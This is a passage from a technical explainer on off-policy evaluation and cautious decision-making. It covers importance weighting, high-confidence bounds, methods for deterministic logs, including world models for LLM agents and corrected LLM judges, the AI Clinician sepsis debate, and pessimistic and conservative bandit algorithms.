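| Self-normalised weights | 0.46 | 29% |
| Per-step weights | 0.60 | 206% |
| Whole-run weights | 1.56 | 285% |

This test favored the direct method, because a model of five states and two actions can be exactly right. Rawat also tested the method with a wrong model on 500 runs of 16 steps. Its error rose from 0.21 to 0.41, and nearly all of that error was bias. The doubly robust error was still higher, at 0.78, and came almost entirely from variance. A longer log would reverse this ranking, because variance shrinks with more data and bias does not.

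Wrong propensities caused much larger errors, because their errors multiply over 16 steps. The per-step estimate was too high by 79 on average. The doubly robust estimate stayed roughly unbiased if its model was right, but its error rose to 6.4. Double robustness protects against bias, but an unbiased estimate can still have too much error to be useful.

Whole-run weights are even less practical on longer tasks. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) compares estimators on simulated walking robots over 768 steps. If the target policy were only 10% more likely than the logging policy to take the recorded action at each step, the whole-run weight would be about 10^32.

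For single decisions, Li (2026, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*) tested policies that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Li simulated logging on five datasets, with no propensity below 0.02. On the two datasets where the true value was known, the median relative errors averaged 2.9% for the direct method, 3.0% for the doubly robust estimate, 4.2% for self-normalised IPS and 5.7% for plain IPS. On data from randomised trials, where the true value could only be estimated, the differences were too small to rank the methods.

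The accuracy of IPS depended less on how random the logging policy was than on how far it disagreed with the target policy. At the least random logging setting, the typical error of IPS exceeded 10% in 8% of test cases when the logging policy used the same scores as the target policy, and in 32% when its scores were unrelated. An engineer can check for this problem by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. It was 56% of the log when the scores were the same and 19% when they were unrelated. This measure was good at showing which logs were risky, but poor at showing which of several policies one could trust on the same log.

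Not recording propensities caused the largest loss of accuracy in the benchmark. When Li had to estimate them from the data, the share of cases in which IPS was off by more than 10% rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the method. The doubly robust error barely changed. Li's logging policy was unusually hard to reconstruct, so many real systems would lose less accuracy. But a system that chooses at random already has the probability it used, and storing one more number per decision takes little space.

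Clipping made no difference in the main tests, where no weight could exceed 50. When Li allowed weights of up to 200, clipping reduced the median IPS error from 11.1% to 9.0%.

### A lower bound as a test before deployment

A company deciding whether to replace a policy needs to know how badly the new one might perform. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a lower bound on the new policy's true performance that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This is difficult because standard bounds depend on the largest weighted return that could occur, even if no weighted return near that size ever does.

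Their solution is to cap the weighted returns. They first rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted returns X₁, …, X_n can't be negative. Replacing each X with Y = min(X, c) can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the policy's value. With probability at least 1 − δ, that value is at least

Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and s² are the average and variance of the capped returns. A low cap discards too much reward, and a high one makes the last term large. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound, because the formula is valid only if the cap doesn't depend on the data it is applied to.

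A test of the bound used the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 100,000 runs of 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. The new method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound based on the range of the data, gave −5,831,000, which is useless for a quantity that can't be negative.

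The bound also holds if the logging policy gives zero probability to some of the target policy's actions. The missing rewards can only lower the estimate, so the method may reject a good policy but doesn't become more likely to approve a bad one.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses the bound in a procedure for replacing a policy. The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable risk of error. The algorithm uses a fifth of the log to find one promising candidate, then uses the rest to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound is above the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the company keeps its current policy.

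It is essential to test only one candidate on the reserved data, because if each test has a 5% chance of approving a bad policy, testing two can raise the risk to 10%. The risk also grows when a company repeats the procedure as new data come in. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" (2015) put the risk after any number of rounds at no more than 2δ, where δ is the risk allowed in each round. Thomas's *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (2017) corrects this limit to kδ after k rounds. At 5% per round, the limit reaches 100% after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

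The exact bound is very cautious. In a test with 100,000 trials on data with a few very large values, it never exceeded the true mean, although it was allowed to 5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, was wrong about 5% of the time even with small samples. It lets a company approve good policies with less data, but its error rate isn't guaranteed. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines the bootstrap with learned models, because bounds based on importance weights can need too much data for fields such as robotics.

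More recent work has made such bounds tighter and easier to use. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) derives bounds from betting strategies and guarantees a maximum width for the resulting interval. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies the approach to buses that can leave their fixed route to pick up passengers. It searches for the policy with the highest lower bound, then uses that bound to decide whether the policy may replace the existing one.

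All these guarantees assume that the future resembles the log. They also assume that rewards depend on the agent's actions and not on its policy, so they would not hold for self-driving cars that other drivers learn to cut off.

### One log, many questions

A logging policy that never randomises gives its chosen action propensity 1 and every other action propensity 0. If the target policy chooses a different action in every situation, all the weights are 0 and IPS cannot estimate the target policy's value. The agent must therefore randomise while the log is being collected. As with Stripe's thresholds, the same random actions can later help evaluate policies that nobody had thought of when the agent took them.

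Rawat describes a later analysis of the first HeartSteps trial that used its random suggestions to compare three policies the trial had never run: sending no suggestions, sending one whenever the person was available, and sending one only when the person was available at home or at work. Compared with sending nothing, the home-or-work policy added an estimated 55 or so steps in the half hour after each decision, or 22% of the average count. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero, so data from 37 people were too few to establish whether the policy was better than sending nothing. Still, the researchers got an estimate for each policy without sending anyone another message.

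Testing more policies on the same log widens the margin of error, but only slowly. To test 1,000 policies named in advance with a total risk of 5%, an engineer can allow each a risk of 0.005%. In the formula for the lower bound, ln(2/δ) then rises from 3.7 to 10.6, which makes the main margin of error about 70% wider. If the engineer uses the log to decide which policies to test, the correction has to account for that too. *SNPL* (2025) does this by adding random noise when it narrows down the candidates, which limits how closely the selection can follow chance patterns in the data.

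Li found that using the same data to design and evaluate a policy made the doubly robust estimate too high. Fitting only the reward model on separate data increased the bias. Designing the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, but the estimate then applies to policies designed on part of the data, not the one designed on all of it.

The data a log must contain also depends on the question. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating a policy requires data only on the states and actions that policy would reach, while finding the best policy requires data on those the best policy would reach. A company can therefore use a log to evaluate a modest change to its current policy even if the log has too little relevant data to evaluate a radical change.

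When the log has too little data on some actions, the agent needs new trials of only those actions. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, designed an agent that uses the log to estimate rewards for well-recorded actions and explores only the others. The more actions the log covers well, the less reward the agent loses to exploration, as long as the estimates from the log are accurate.

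## Estimating untaken actions when nothing was randomised

Many logs contain no random trials of the actions someone wants to evaluate. A fraud filter may block every payment above its threshold, a website may show each user the ranking with the highest score, and doctors choose treatments using their own judgment. If a log has no examples of an action in some situation, the data alone cannot narrow the estimate of its value there beyond the range of possible rewards. Any narrower estimate needs an assumption that the log cannot fully test.

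### What the data leave open

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in 30% of cases a target policy takes actions that the logging policy would never take. In the other 70%, its average reward is 0.6, which contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to its value. The unsupported actions contribute between 0 and 0.3, so the policy's value lies between 0.42 and 0.72. A longer log makes the 0.42 more precise, but the interval stays 0.3 wide. If the current policy earns 0.40, the target policy is better even in the worst case, but if it earns 0.55, we can't tell from the log which is better.

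The width of the interval is the range of rewards times the average probability that the target policy gives to unsupported actions, which Sachdeva and colleagues call the support divergence. An engineer can estimate the divergence from recorded propensities, because it is the amount by which the average weight used in inverse propensity scoring (IPS) falls below 1 over a long log. In this example the weights average 0.7, so the divergence is about 0.3.

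IPS gives a single number, not an interval. It counts the missing rewards as 0, so its estimate here is 0.42, the lowest possible value. If the engineer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0, the estimate becomes −0.28. This is 0.72 on the original scale, the highest possible value.

The bias from unsupported actions is dangerous when an algorithm uses IPS to choose a policy. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, each with a reward of −1, IPS leaves out −0.6 of its value and estimates it at −0.1, the same as the good policy, even with unlimited data.

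### Restricting the policy or filling in the rewards

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The simplest forbids every unsupported action and rescales the probabilities of the others. IPS is then unbiased, but the new policy can never take the best action in a situation if the old policy never took it there. The system must also compute the old policy's probabilities at every decision, and after several rounds of learning it needs those of all the earlier policies too.

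Another remedy is to fill in a reward for each unsupported action. The engineer can assume the lowest possible reward, a form of pessimism, or use a model that predicts rewards from similar cases. The doubly robust estimate automatically uses the model's prediction wherever the log has no data to correct it. If the model predicts 0.5 for the unsupported actions in the example above and their true average is 0.2, the estimate is too high by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, however long the log is.

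The remaining remedy limits how often the new policy may take unsupported actions. With a limit of 5% and rewards between 0 and 1, these actions can shift the policy's value by at most 0.05. The method needs no reward model, and it can enforce the limit by keeping the average weight close to 1.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on credit-card data and on CIFAR10, a collection of labelled images, where the action was to choose a label. They removed support by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Forbidding unsupported actions worked poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best one, but limiting their use worked well on both datasets. On the images, this second method's accuracy fell only from 88% to 85% as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43% to 81%. The doubly robust method also did well, but it did much worse when the researchers gave its reward model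 fewer input features.

Limiting unsupported actions helps an engineer find a good policy close to the old one, but it does not estimate the value of those actions.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A policy that never randomises can still produce something close to an experiment at the point where its decision changes. If a company sends coupons to customers who score at least 20, customers who score 19.9 and 20.1 are nearly alike, but only those at 20.1 get coupons. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. It assumes that average spending would change smoothly with the score if everyone got a coupon, and also if no one did, so a sudden jump at 20 is the effect of the coupon.

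*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to policies with many inputs and several actions. The method makes slightly altered copies of each case and checks what the logging policy would do with them. If the policy would take action A for 60% of the copies and B for 40%, the case lies near a boundary, and the method treats these shares as approximate propensities. It uses only such cases to estimate the difference in reward between A and B. It then takes the logging policy's average reward and adds the difference wherever the target policy would switch from one action to the other.

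Suppose customers spend $15 on average when 80% of them get coupons, and spending jumps by $2 at the threshold. The method predicts that sending coupons to everyone would raise the average by 0.2 × $2, to $15.40. This assumes that a coupon has the same effect on every customer. If a coupon would add only $0.50 on average for those who now get none, the true average would be $15.10. Without the assumption, the estimate holds only for customers near the threshold, so it can guide only small changes to the policy.

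In a simulation with 50,000 cases and a logging policy that never randomised, the method's typical error was about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a reward model of the wrong form. The simulated actions had constant effects, so the result doesn't show what happens when effects vary.

Narita and colleagues also applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that sent a coupon worth $8.34 to the 80% of new customers for whom a model predicted the largest effect. Customers who received the coupon spent less than those who did not, by 17% of average spending, apparently because the model tended to select people who were unlikely to buy anything. Near the threshold, the coupon raised spending by an estimated 35% to 92% of the average, depending on how close to the threshold customers had to be to be included. The narrowest comparison used 2,758 customers and had a standard error of 59 percentage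 points, so the true effect could have been zero. The widest used 9,602 customers and gave an estimated increase of 72%, with a standard error of 21 points.

Mercari takes 10% of each sale, so a coupon pays for itself if each dollar of discount brings in more than $10 of purchases. The estimates ranged from $80 to $134, which supports offering the coupon to somewhat more customers. They are weaker evidence for offering it to everyone, because Mercari's policy ranked customers by predicted effect, which makes sense only if the effect varies.

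At Stripe, a similar comparison could estimate the fraud rate among payments that score 51 from the rate among those that score 49, but it would be little help in estimating the rate among payments that score 95.

### Using the randomness of clicks

Even when a website always shows a user the same ranking, the user's clicks are random. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) use this randomness in place of randomness in the policy in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies*. Their estimator weights the reward that follows a click by the probability that the user would click the item under the new policy, divided by the probability under the old one.

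The table uses the click probabilities from their example with three items. The average purchases are made up to show the calculation.

| Item | Click probability, old policy | Click probability, new policy | Weight | Average purchase after a click | Revenue, old policy | Estimated revenue, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.69 | $1 | $0.80 | $0.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.78 | $2 | $1.00 | $0.78 |
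| 3 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.40 | $5 | $1.00 | $2.40 |
| Total | | | | | $2.80 | $3.73 |

The old policy always puts item 3 last, but one user in five clicks it anyway, and their purchases show what a click on it is worth. The new policy often places it higher, so it gets more clicks.

The estimate is unbiased if users have some chance under the old policy of clicking every item they might click under the new one, and if the average purchase after a click does not depend on the other items in the ranking. In simulations, moderate violations of the second condition increased the error only slightly.

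The method also needs click probabilities, including those for rankings the website never showed. Clicks on item 3 in last place show what buyers spend on it, but not how many more people would click it if it were ranked first. Tanaka and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a neural network trained on the log. The method therefore still extrapolates, but from clicks, which are much more common than purchases. In their simulations, using these estimates instead of the true probabilities added only a small bias.

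Those simulations showed all six items to every user. A harder test used viewing data from the video app Kuaishou, with simulated clicks and only six of ten items in each ranking. An item that the old policy never shows a user gets no clicks from that user, so the first condition can fail. The estimates in this test were noticeably biased, but still more accurate than those of the standard methods.

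### Simulating a language-model agent's environment

An agent that browses a website or searches documents takes many steps, and a new agent soon reaches pages that the old one never saw. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a model of the environment on the old agent's runs and let the new agent act inside it. This world model doesn't need propensities, so it suits logs from several agents or from models whose probabilities are unavailable.

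The simulation works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each observation in the log, such as a web page, into a list of numbers.
2. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into data by removing the noise in stages, learns to generate the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action.
3. An adapter converts the generated numbers into a form that the new agent can read, and the agent chooses its next action.
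4. The world model generates the next observation, and the two take turns until the run ends.
5. A separate part of the model predicts the reward at each step, and the average total over many simulated runs is the estimate.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on question answering, text-based science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. They made versions of each new agent with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones, then ran every version in the real environment. The table shows how well each method ranked the versions, as a rank correlation from −1 (exactly backwards) to 1 (perfect).

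| Method | Mean rank correlation over six tests | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion world model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Whole-run weights | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The weighting methods did badly even though the researchers gave them the old agent's probabilities. The weights for whole runs differed by 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and some of the good results for self-normalised weights were rounding artefacts.

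The world model's results are promising, but five of the six tests compared only five versions of an agent, and the sixth compared ten. In the test with the lowest correlation, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The versions also differed mainly in how often they acted at random, and that difference is probably easier to detect than one between two competent agents.

A correct ranking doesn't imply accurate values. If the simulator halved every agent's success rate, the rank correlation would not change, but a company that needed a success rate of at least 80% would be misled. At each step, the model is guided towards observations after which the new agent's later actions would be likely. This guidance improves the ranking, and removing it lowered the correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30. But it may distort the estimated values, because a real website's next page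 doesn't depend on what the agent will do later.

The simulator also has to extrapolate when an action is unlike anything in the log. If no recorded agent ever cancelled an order, the model predicts the result of a cancellation from how the website generally behaves. The tests did not cover agents whose behaviour lay entirely outside the log.

### Matching a language model's responses by meaning

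When a language model only answers questions, an engineer can collect a new model's responses without showing them to users, but human ratings usually exist only for older models' responses. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) estimates how people would rate the new responses from ratings of older responses with similar meanings.

The method starts with other language models as judges and corrects their errors:

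Estimate = average judge score of the new responses + Σ wᵢ(human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

The sum runs over the old responses, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The method first turns every prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then sets the weights by matching new responses to old ones with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty grows with the difference in meaning. This is called an optimal transport problem. In its simplest form, each new response gives its share of the weight to the most similar old one. The practical version spreads the weight slightly more widely.

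Suppose the judges overrate short answers by 0.05 and long ones by 0.20, and they give the new responses an average of 0.70. If 30% of the old responses and 80% of the new ones are long, the judges overrate the old responses by 0.095 on average and the new ones by 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.17. Subtracting the old responses' average error from 0.70 gives 0.605, but the correct estimate is 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53. Matching by meaning should come close to 0.53, even if nobody has noticed that length affects the judges' error.

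Xiang and colleagues tested this on two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often people would prefer a model's response to a competitor's. The table shows the average error in this win rate when they estimated it with a weighted combination of small judge models.

| Responses evaluated | Matching by meaning | Best alternative correction | One large judge, no correction |
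|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 | 0.049 | 0.086 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.228 |

The judges in the first two columns of results each had fewer than 15 billion parameters, while the large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, had 671 billion. Correcting with human ratings therefore mattered more than the judge's size. The method's advantage was less reliable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the standard deviation of the error over ten repetitions was 0.077, more than three times the gap between the method and its best competitor.

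The method assumes that every kind of new response resembles some old response that people have rated, and that judges make similar errors on responses with similar meanings. Both assumptions can fail. A much more capable model may write proofs or programs unlike anything in the old data, and the models in these tests are all several generations old. Small differences in wording can also matter a lot. Liu and colleagues trained their own encoder because standard ones may treat two texts that differ only by a "not" as nearly identical. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

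### Hidden reasons: the AI Clinician

The methods so far assume that the log contains whatever influenced both the old policy's choices and their results. This assumption is reasonable when the old policy was a program with recorded inputs. But doctors also respond to things that are never recorded, such as how a patient looks. An unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome is a hidden confounder, and it can bias the estimates even for treatments that doctors use often.

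Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. Doctors can see how severe each case is but don't record it. They give the drug to 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones. On average, 33.6 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated ones. The drug appears to nearly double the death rate, although it lowers the rate by a fifth in both groups. More records of the same kind would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

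The best-known attempt to learn treatments from such records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. The researchers sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses into 25 actions, with one decision every four hours. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

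The system learned from about 17,000 admissions to intensive care at one hospital. On another 79,000 admissions at 128 hospitals, the estimated value of its policy, using self-normalised weights, was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. It recommended less fluid on average and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations had the lowest death rate. That last result is weak evidence, because patients who need unusual doses may also be the most likely to die.

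Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged these conclusions. They analysed 5,366 patients and found that a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the weights for a no-treatment policy keep only patients who received no treatment, and these are the healthiest. They argued that because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give, the same bias can't explain its score. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small part of the data.

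The reply explains the high score for no treatment, but concedes that the method can favour a policy merely because of which patients happened to be treated as it recommends. The AI Clinician's tendency to recommend vasopressors rules out the simplest form of this bias, but the patients whose treatment matched its advice may still have been healthier in ways that nobody recorded.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found more general problems in data on 19,275 sepsis patients. Their authors include three of the AI Clinician's developers. They report that:

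- Learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm concluded that something doctors rarely tried might work better.
- Repeating the learning process with a different random grouping of patients into 100 states gave the same recommendation only 26% of the time.
- A model of the patients put the learned policy's value at about 70, although a value of 50 would already mean that nobody died.
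- Estimates based on weights varied too much to separate the learned policy clearly from random treatment or no treatment.

The first problem is the reverse of the hot stove effect. An agent that learns only from records never tries the actions it overrates, so it never corrects its overestimates.

The last problem is the length of the treatment. Even if a doctor's choice agreed with the learned policy 60% of the time at each step, only about one patient in 770 would match it over all 13 steps. The developers noted that in 513 of the 750 states, at least 5% of the recorded decisions agreed with the AI Clinician's recommendation. This shows that it rarely recommends an action that doctors almost never take, but a full course of treatment can still be very rare even if none of its individual steps are.

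Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that a database contains every confounder, so researchers have to rely on medical knowledge. A simulation can show how much a missing confounder distorts estimates of a policy's value. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, who hid simulated patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. Both weighting and a learned model gave the resulting policy a high estimated value, but it performed poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

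The AI Clinician's developers wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and needed prospective tests first. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how intensive-care clinicians respond to such advice, repeats an estimate that models of this kind could cut the death rate from about 13% to 5%, but leaves open whether clinicians who use them do better than those who don't.

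### Running a system without letting it act

A hospital can test a system on live patients without changing their treatment. The system receives each patient's data and records what it would do, while doctors decide as usual without seeing its advice. Engineers often call this shadow mode or silent running.

Silent running can reveal faults that don't show up in an old database. For example, the AI Clinician learned from some laboratory results that doctors would not yet have had when they made their decisions. In live use those results would be missing, and the hospital would notice. The hospital can also compare the system's forecasts with what happens under the doctors' treatment, and have specialists review any recommendation that looks dangerous.

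But silent running doesn't show the results of treatments the doctors don't give. Suppose the system makes one decision for each of 1,000 patients and agrees with the doctors on 700, of whom 630 survive. Of the other 300 patients, 210 survive under the doctors' treatment. The doctors' survival rate is 84%. The system's survival rate would have been between 63%, if all 300 had died under its treatment, and 93%, if all had survived. The interval is again 0.3 wide, and running the system silently for another year would not narrow it unless the rate of disagreement fell.

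Hidden confounders do not affect these bounds. The 700 patients received the treatment the system recommended, so their outcomes are the ones the system would have produced, whatever the doctors' reasons were. A narrower estimate would have to assume that the other 300 would respond like patients who received the recommended treatment, and hidden confounders can make that assumption false.

When decisions are made in series, the comparison is valid only until the first disagreement. If the system would have given less fluid at noon, its advice at four o'clock is for a patient who received more. Even an accurate forecast of that patient's condition may not show how the patient would have fared on less fluid.

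The disagreements do show where a randomised trial would be useful. A trial that included all 1,000 patients would give 700 of them the same treatment in either group. The hospital could randomise only those of the other 300 for whom doctors consider both treatments acceptable.

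## Choosing cautiously with pessimism and trusted baselines

An agent can choose safely even while its estimates of most actions remain poor. To do so, it needs to interpret its data cautiously, have a baseline policy to fall back on, or both. For example, if a hospital can't tell whether a new system would treat a patient better than its doctors do, it can leave the treatment to the doctors.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

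A pessimistic agent takes the action with the highest value of

estimate − penalty,

where the penalty grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose an agent estimates one action at 0.6 ± 0.02 and another at 0.7 ± 0.3, and uses the margin of error as the penalty. The actions then score 0.58 and 0.40, so the agent takes the well-tried one. A greedy agent would take the other. So would an agent that adds the margin as a bonus, as UCB1 does, because the scores would then be 0.62 and 1.00.

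The penalty matters most when an agent learns from a fixed log and can't collect more data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains that a greedy choice can go wrong there because, if the log contains many rarely tried actions, one of them will probably look excellent by luck. Suppose the log has 10,000 trials of an action worth 0.5 and one trial each of 100 worthless actions, and the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1. The highest reward among the worthless actions will typically be about 2.5, so a greedy agent is almost certain to choose one of them. If the agent subtracts a penalty of 4/√N from its estimate for an action with N trials, it chooses a worthless action in fewer than one log in 2,000.

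### What the offline guarantee requires

Pessimism has a guarantee that greedy choice lacks. Let μ(a) be the true value of action a, m(a) its estimate and Γ(a) its penalty, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. If a* is the best action and â is the one the agent chooses, then

μ(â) ≥ m(â) − Γ(â) ≥ m(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The first and last steps hold because each penalty is at least as large as the error in its estimate, and the middle step holds because â has the highest score. The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty of the best action, however uncertain the other estimates are. For a greedy agent, the same argument bounds the loss by Γ(a*) + Γ(â), which can be large whenever the agent picks a rarely tried action.

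Jin and colleagues proved a similar result for sequences of decisions. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts the penalty, and picks the action with the highest result. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the loss is at most

2 Σ E[Γ(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps and the expectation is over the states and actions that the best policy would encounter. If a task has ten steps and every penalty along the best policy's path is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.4, even if the log says almost nothing about the rest of the problem.

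The log therefore only has to cover one good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that if the log covers the best policy poorly but another good policy well, the agent can still do nearly as well as that other policy. The agent can also do much better than the policy that produced the log, because frequent bad actions in the log do not hurt its performance. Jin and colleagues proved that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

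The guarantee assumes little about how the log's actions were chosen, but it requires that each reward and next state depend only on the recorded state and action. Hidden confounders violate this requirement, and a penalty that shrinks as the log grows can't correct for them.

Pessimism handles some traps well. If the log contains no trial of an action, a valid penalty has to allow for the worst possible outcome, so the agent avoids the action whenever it has a better-documented alternative. But the designer has to know how bad the worst outcome is. If the designer sets the bottom of the reward scale at the worst result in the log and the trap is worse, the penalty is too small.

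Rare disasters are harder to guard against. An action that is fatal 1% of the time can easily cause no deaths in 100 recorded trials, and a penalty based only on how much the recorded results vary would then be close to zero. A valid penalty has to allow for harm that does not appear in the records, since 100 safe trials are still compatible with a death rate of about 3%.

### Why pessimism leaves the estimates wrong

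A pessimistic score is deliberately too low. If the little-tried action is worth 0.7, its score of 0.4 is an error of −0.3. An agent that stores the estimate and the penalty separately avoids this error, but its data still only place the value between 0.4 and 1.

Acting on these scores doesn't correct them. If the actions give rewards of 0 or 1, the two margins correspond to roughly 2,300 and 9 trials. The little-tried action would need about 47 more trials at the same success rate before its margin shrank to 0.12 and its score matched the other action's 0.58. A purely pessimistic agent never runs those trials because it always takes the other action, so only that action's margin shrinks.

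The hot stove effect keeps a greedy agent from retrying actions that had bad early results, and pessimism can keep an agent from retrying even those that had good ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a pessimistic policy also avoids whole regions of a problem, even if their true value is high. This drawback is acceptable when the agent can't collect more data anyway. Pessimism also protects against the opposite error, which the sepsis policies made when they overrated rarely tried treatments. An agent that can still experiment loses more by being pessimistic, because it gives up evidence it could have collected.

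### Exploring on a budget

An agent with a trusted baseline policy can experiment and still limit its losses. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company whose website earns a steady income. The manager wants to test other designs, but total income must never fall more than 10% below what the usual design would have earned. If the usual design has a mean reward of μ₀ and the company can afford to lose a share α, the total expected reward after t steps must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t for every t.

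The agent's budget is the amount by which its total exceeds this minimum. Suppose μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, so the minimum rises by 0.45 per step. Each use of the default action adds 0.05 to the budget, and a trial that earns nothing subtracts 0.45. After nine default steps the budget is 0.45, so the agent can try any action once without falling below the minimum. If the trial earns nothing, the total after ten steps is 4.5, exactly the minimum.

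The agent doesn't know what its trials are worth, so the Conservative UCB algorithm combines optimism and pessimism:

1. Like UCB1, it picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate.
2. It calculates what the budget would be after taking that action, using a pessimistic estimate for every alternative it has tried or is about to try.
3. If the result is not negative, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the default.

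The pessimistic estimates slow the start. Suppose there are four alternatives, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent accepts a 1% risk of breaking the limit. Under the simpler of the paper's two formulas, the pessimistic estimate of an action worth 0.6 stays at 0 for about the first 110 trials, so the agent needs about 1,000 default steps to offset them. The process speeds up later because the agent recalculates the whole budget with its latest estimates, so better evidence about an action also raises the credit for its earlier trials.

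Wu and colleagues proved that the algorithm keeps to the limit at every step with the chosen probability. The limit adds a term to the ordinary regret that is proportional to 1/(αμ₀) and grows only logarithmically with time. Building up a large enough budget before exploring would instead multiply the regret. In their simulations with α at 0.1, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as unrestricted UCB. Because it explores optimistically whenever the limit allows, it also corrects underestimates that a purely pessimistic agent would keep.

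The budget gives little protection against a trap. The proof assumes that every action has a mean reward between 0 and 1 and that the agent faces the same choice again afterwards, so one trial can reduce the total reward by only a bounded amount. If the trial after nine default steps is fatal and every later reward is 0, the total meets the minimum at step 10 and misses it from step 11 onwards. A designer who knows that one trial could lose 1,000 could make the agent build up enough budget first, which would take about 20,000 default steps. The agent would then be allowed to lose the 1,000, even if no amount of earlier reward could make that harm acceptable.

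### When the baseline can't undo the damage

In a problem with many states, returning to the baseline policy may not restore its usual results. For example, a shop that tries ordering less stock can return to its old ordering rule, but it will start with empty shelves. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the budget to such problems. Before each stretch of steps, its algorithm pessimistically estimates the reward a new policy would earn, accounting for its starting state. The algorithm runs the new policy only if total reward would stay above the required share of what the baseline would have earned from the beginning.

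They tested it on a shop that can hold six items and faces random demand. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. The algorithm kept to the limit at every setting they tried, while a version that didn't enforce the limit often broke it early on.

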